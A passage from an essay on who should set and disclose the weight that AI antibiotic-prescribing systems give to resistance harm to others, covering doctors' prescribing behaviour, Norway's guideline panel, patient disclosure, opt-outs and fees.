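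That survey took place in 2000, and pneumonia is more dangerous than a bladder infection, but later research had similar findings. According to *Determinants of in-hospital antibiotic prescription behaviour*, doctors' beliefs about resistance rarely came up as an influence on prescribing. Krockow's (2019) review of interviews with hospital doctors, *Balancing the risks to individual and society*, describes broad-spectrum drugs as the easy option. Doctors saw them as effective and low-risk, and choosing one took little thought and kept patients content. *A qualitative study of the factors impacting implementation* of a national plan against resistance reports that doctors mostly considered risks to current patients, not future ones.

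Family doctors often say that patients press them for antibiotics. *Between Patient Pressure and Professional Responsibility* (Horváth, Szepesi and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 80.6% said patients expected antibiotics and 87.2% said they resisted the pressure. But 56.1% had prescribed the rest of a course that a patient had started on their own at least once in the past six months. Dao and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors overestimated how much their patients wanted antibiotics, so some of the pressure may be imagined.

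Metlay concludes that guidelines and education alone won't be enough and that stronger measures may be needed. Modlin would instead appeal to the patient's own interest in avoiding needless antibiotics. That argument can't justify giving the woman in the running case the drug with the 80% chance, and a hospital that used the argument in her case would mislead both its doctors and its patients.

### Who should choose the number

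"Who decides whom should be given antibiotics or not?" asked one participant in the Swedish discussions. That depends partly on which part of the decision is meant. Microbiologists and economists are the right people to estimate *H*, the harm to others from a course of broad-spectrum antibiotics. They have no special authority over λ, the weight given to that harm, because no one can work out from how bacteria spread how much a stranger's illness should count against a patient's.

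Developers have the weakest claim to set λ. They know the software best, but their customers may prefer a lenient system or a cheap one, and patients can't vote them out. One company's choice could also apply in thousands of clinics without anyone outside the company knowing. Developers should build the setting, publish its value and record its effects, but someone else should choose the value.

A hospital committee knows the local bacteria and has to face the patients its rules affect, but much of the harm falls on people elsewhere. If only a fifth of the harm from a broad course fell on the hospital's own patients, a committee that counted only them would, at a price of $17.40, allow the broad drug for an advantage of about 1.4 percentage points. A committee that counted everybody would require 7. A conscientious committee would count everybody, but a hospital under pressure to cure its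 own patients quickly has little reason to.

A national panel can count harm across the whole country. One example is the panel behind Norway's 2013 guidelines for antibiotics in hospitals. Feiring and Walter (2017), in *Antimicrobial stewardship*, studied the documents behind the guidelines and interviewed eight doctors who knew them well. More than 80 health professionals helped develop the guidelines over two years. The panel graded each recommendation as strong or conditional, partly by weighing patients' needs against the risk that antibiotic resistance poses to society.

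Feiring and Walter judge the process by four conditions for setting limits fairly, which they take from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin:

- The reasons must be ones that everyone affected can accept as relevant.
- The decisions and the reasons for them must be public.
- People must be able to challenge a decision and have it revised.
- Someone must make sure that the process meets the other three conditions.

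The doctors thought the Norwegian process did well on all four, but their approval is weak evidence because five of the eight had helped write the guidelines. A heated public argument over the sepsis advice suggests that some of their colleagues trusted the process less. The argument led the panel to reassess the evidence on that point.

Only two patient representatives took part in the Norwegian process, alongside more than 80 professionals. The guidelines' stated purpose was to provide the most effective antibiotic with the least possible resistance. No drug is always best on both counts, so that purpose doesn't specify how much effectiveness the panel would give up for less resistance. The panel must have made that trade-off in its recommendations, but outsiders couldn't tell what weight, λ, it had used. Feiring and Walter want future guidelines to discuss the ethics openly, and they expect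 patient involvement to matter more as limits on antibiotics come to need broad public acceptance.

Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide how people should share a risk, because voters can replace their members. But they are slow, and couldn't sensibly set a figure for each drug and infection. They also don't answer to foreigners or to people not yet born, who will suffer much of the harm. Ito and colleagues doubt that a referendum would make the World AI the standard, and their results support them. But a vote on such an extreme AI is weak evidence of how people would vote on a modest weight with protection for the severely ill.

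The most defensible arrangement divides the work among government, a national panel and hospitals. A legislature, or a minister who answers to it, could set a range for λ, require that λ be published and protect severely ill patients from its effects. A national panel that includes many more than two patients could then choose a value within that range and publish estimates of *H*. Hospitals could adjust those estimates for local resistance but shouldn't be free to lower λ. Britain did something similar when ministers asked for wider advice on vaccinating teenagers after an expert committee had concentrated on the teenagers' own health.

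Whoever chooses the weight should also take responsibility for the failures it causes. As long as doctors expect to be blamed, as most of those in Singapore did, they have good reason to ignore the system.

### What patients should know

Patients should know when other people's interests have changed the advice they get. A published guideline isn't enough, because few people with a bladder infection will look one up. But if every recommendation came with a long explanation, patients would soon stop reading them.

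The system should in any case record the recommendation it would make with λ at zero, and the clinic can use that record to decide how much to tell each patient. If that recommendation matches the actual advice, a general notice that the clinic takes resistance into account is enough. If the two differ, the patient should see both options and learn who set the policy, though an emergency patient could be told afterwards.

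Some patients who are told about the broad drug will surely demand it, and some doctors may fear that all of them will. But the American respondents who had read about the harms of resistance gave society's interests roughly as much weight as the individual's, though slightly less when they themselves were the patient. If most patients did object once they understood the policy, that would be a reason to reconsider it rather than hide it from them.

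Modlin recommends that doctors discuss the risks and benefits of an antibiotic with the patient and reach a decision that both consider to be in her best interest. Under an integrated objective, they would also have to discuss other people's interests. Most of the Singapore doctors said they would try to persuade a patient who refused the AI's "best treatment" for fear of side effects, and only ten suggested looking for an alternative. Such persuasion would be dishonest if "best" took other people's interests into account and the patient wasn't told.

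### Whether patients may refuse

A patient can always refuse a drug. She should also be able to refuse the software and have a doctor decide instead, perhaps because she distrusts it or doesn't want it to use her records. But refusing the software doesn't entitle her to the broad-spectrum drug. If refusing removed the weight given to harm to others, everyone who wanted that drug would refuse.

Ito and colleagues conclude that letting their two AIs coexist can't solve the problem, because patients may drift towards the one that ignores resistance as long as it is available. When their data are split by country and sex, Swedish men were the group most willing to accept the World AI for their own care, and only 34.9% of them chose it. At that rate, about 65 in 100 patients would refuse a real system, though a milder one would presumably lose fewer.

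The weight should therefore apply to the choice of drug, whether a program or a doctor makes that choice. A woman who refuses the software would see a doctor who works under the same limits and can grant the same exceptions. This is easier to arrange with a menu than with an integrated objective, because a doctor can follow a list of permitted drugs but can't calculate λ × *H* for each patient. A hospital with an integrated objective would need to turn it into a simple rule that doctors can follow for patients who opt out.

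Patients could also be allowed to opt out for a fee. Ito and colleagues suggest charging more for consultations that use the Individual AI, in line with Giubilini's proposal to tax antibiotics for minor infections. If the fee equalled the harm to others, say $17.40, a woman whose extra chance of cure was worth $37 to her would pay it, and the result would match a system with λ at 1. But a poorer woman with the same infection might be unable to pay and would take the weaker drug. In a country like Norway, where taxes fund hospital care and doctors choose antibiotics without regard to a patient's ability to pay, such a fee would bring back the inequality that the health service exists to prevent. An appeal based on medical need is fairer, even though it leaves some patients without the drug they would have chosen.
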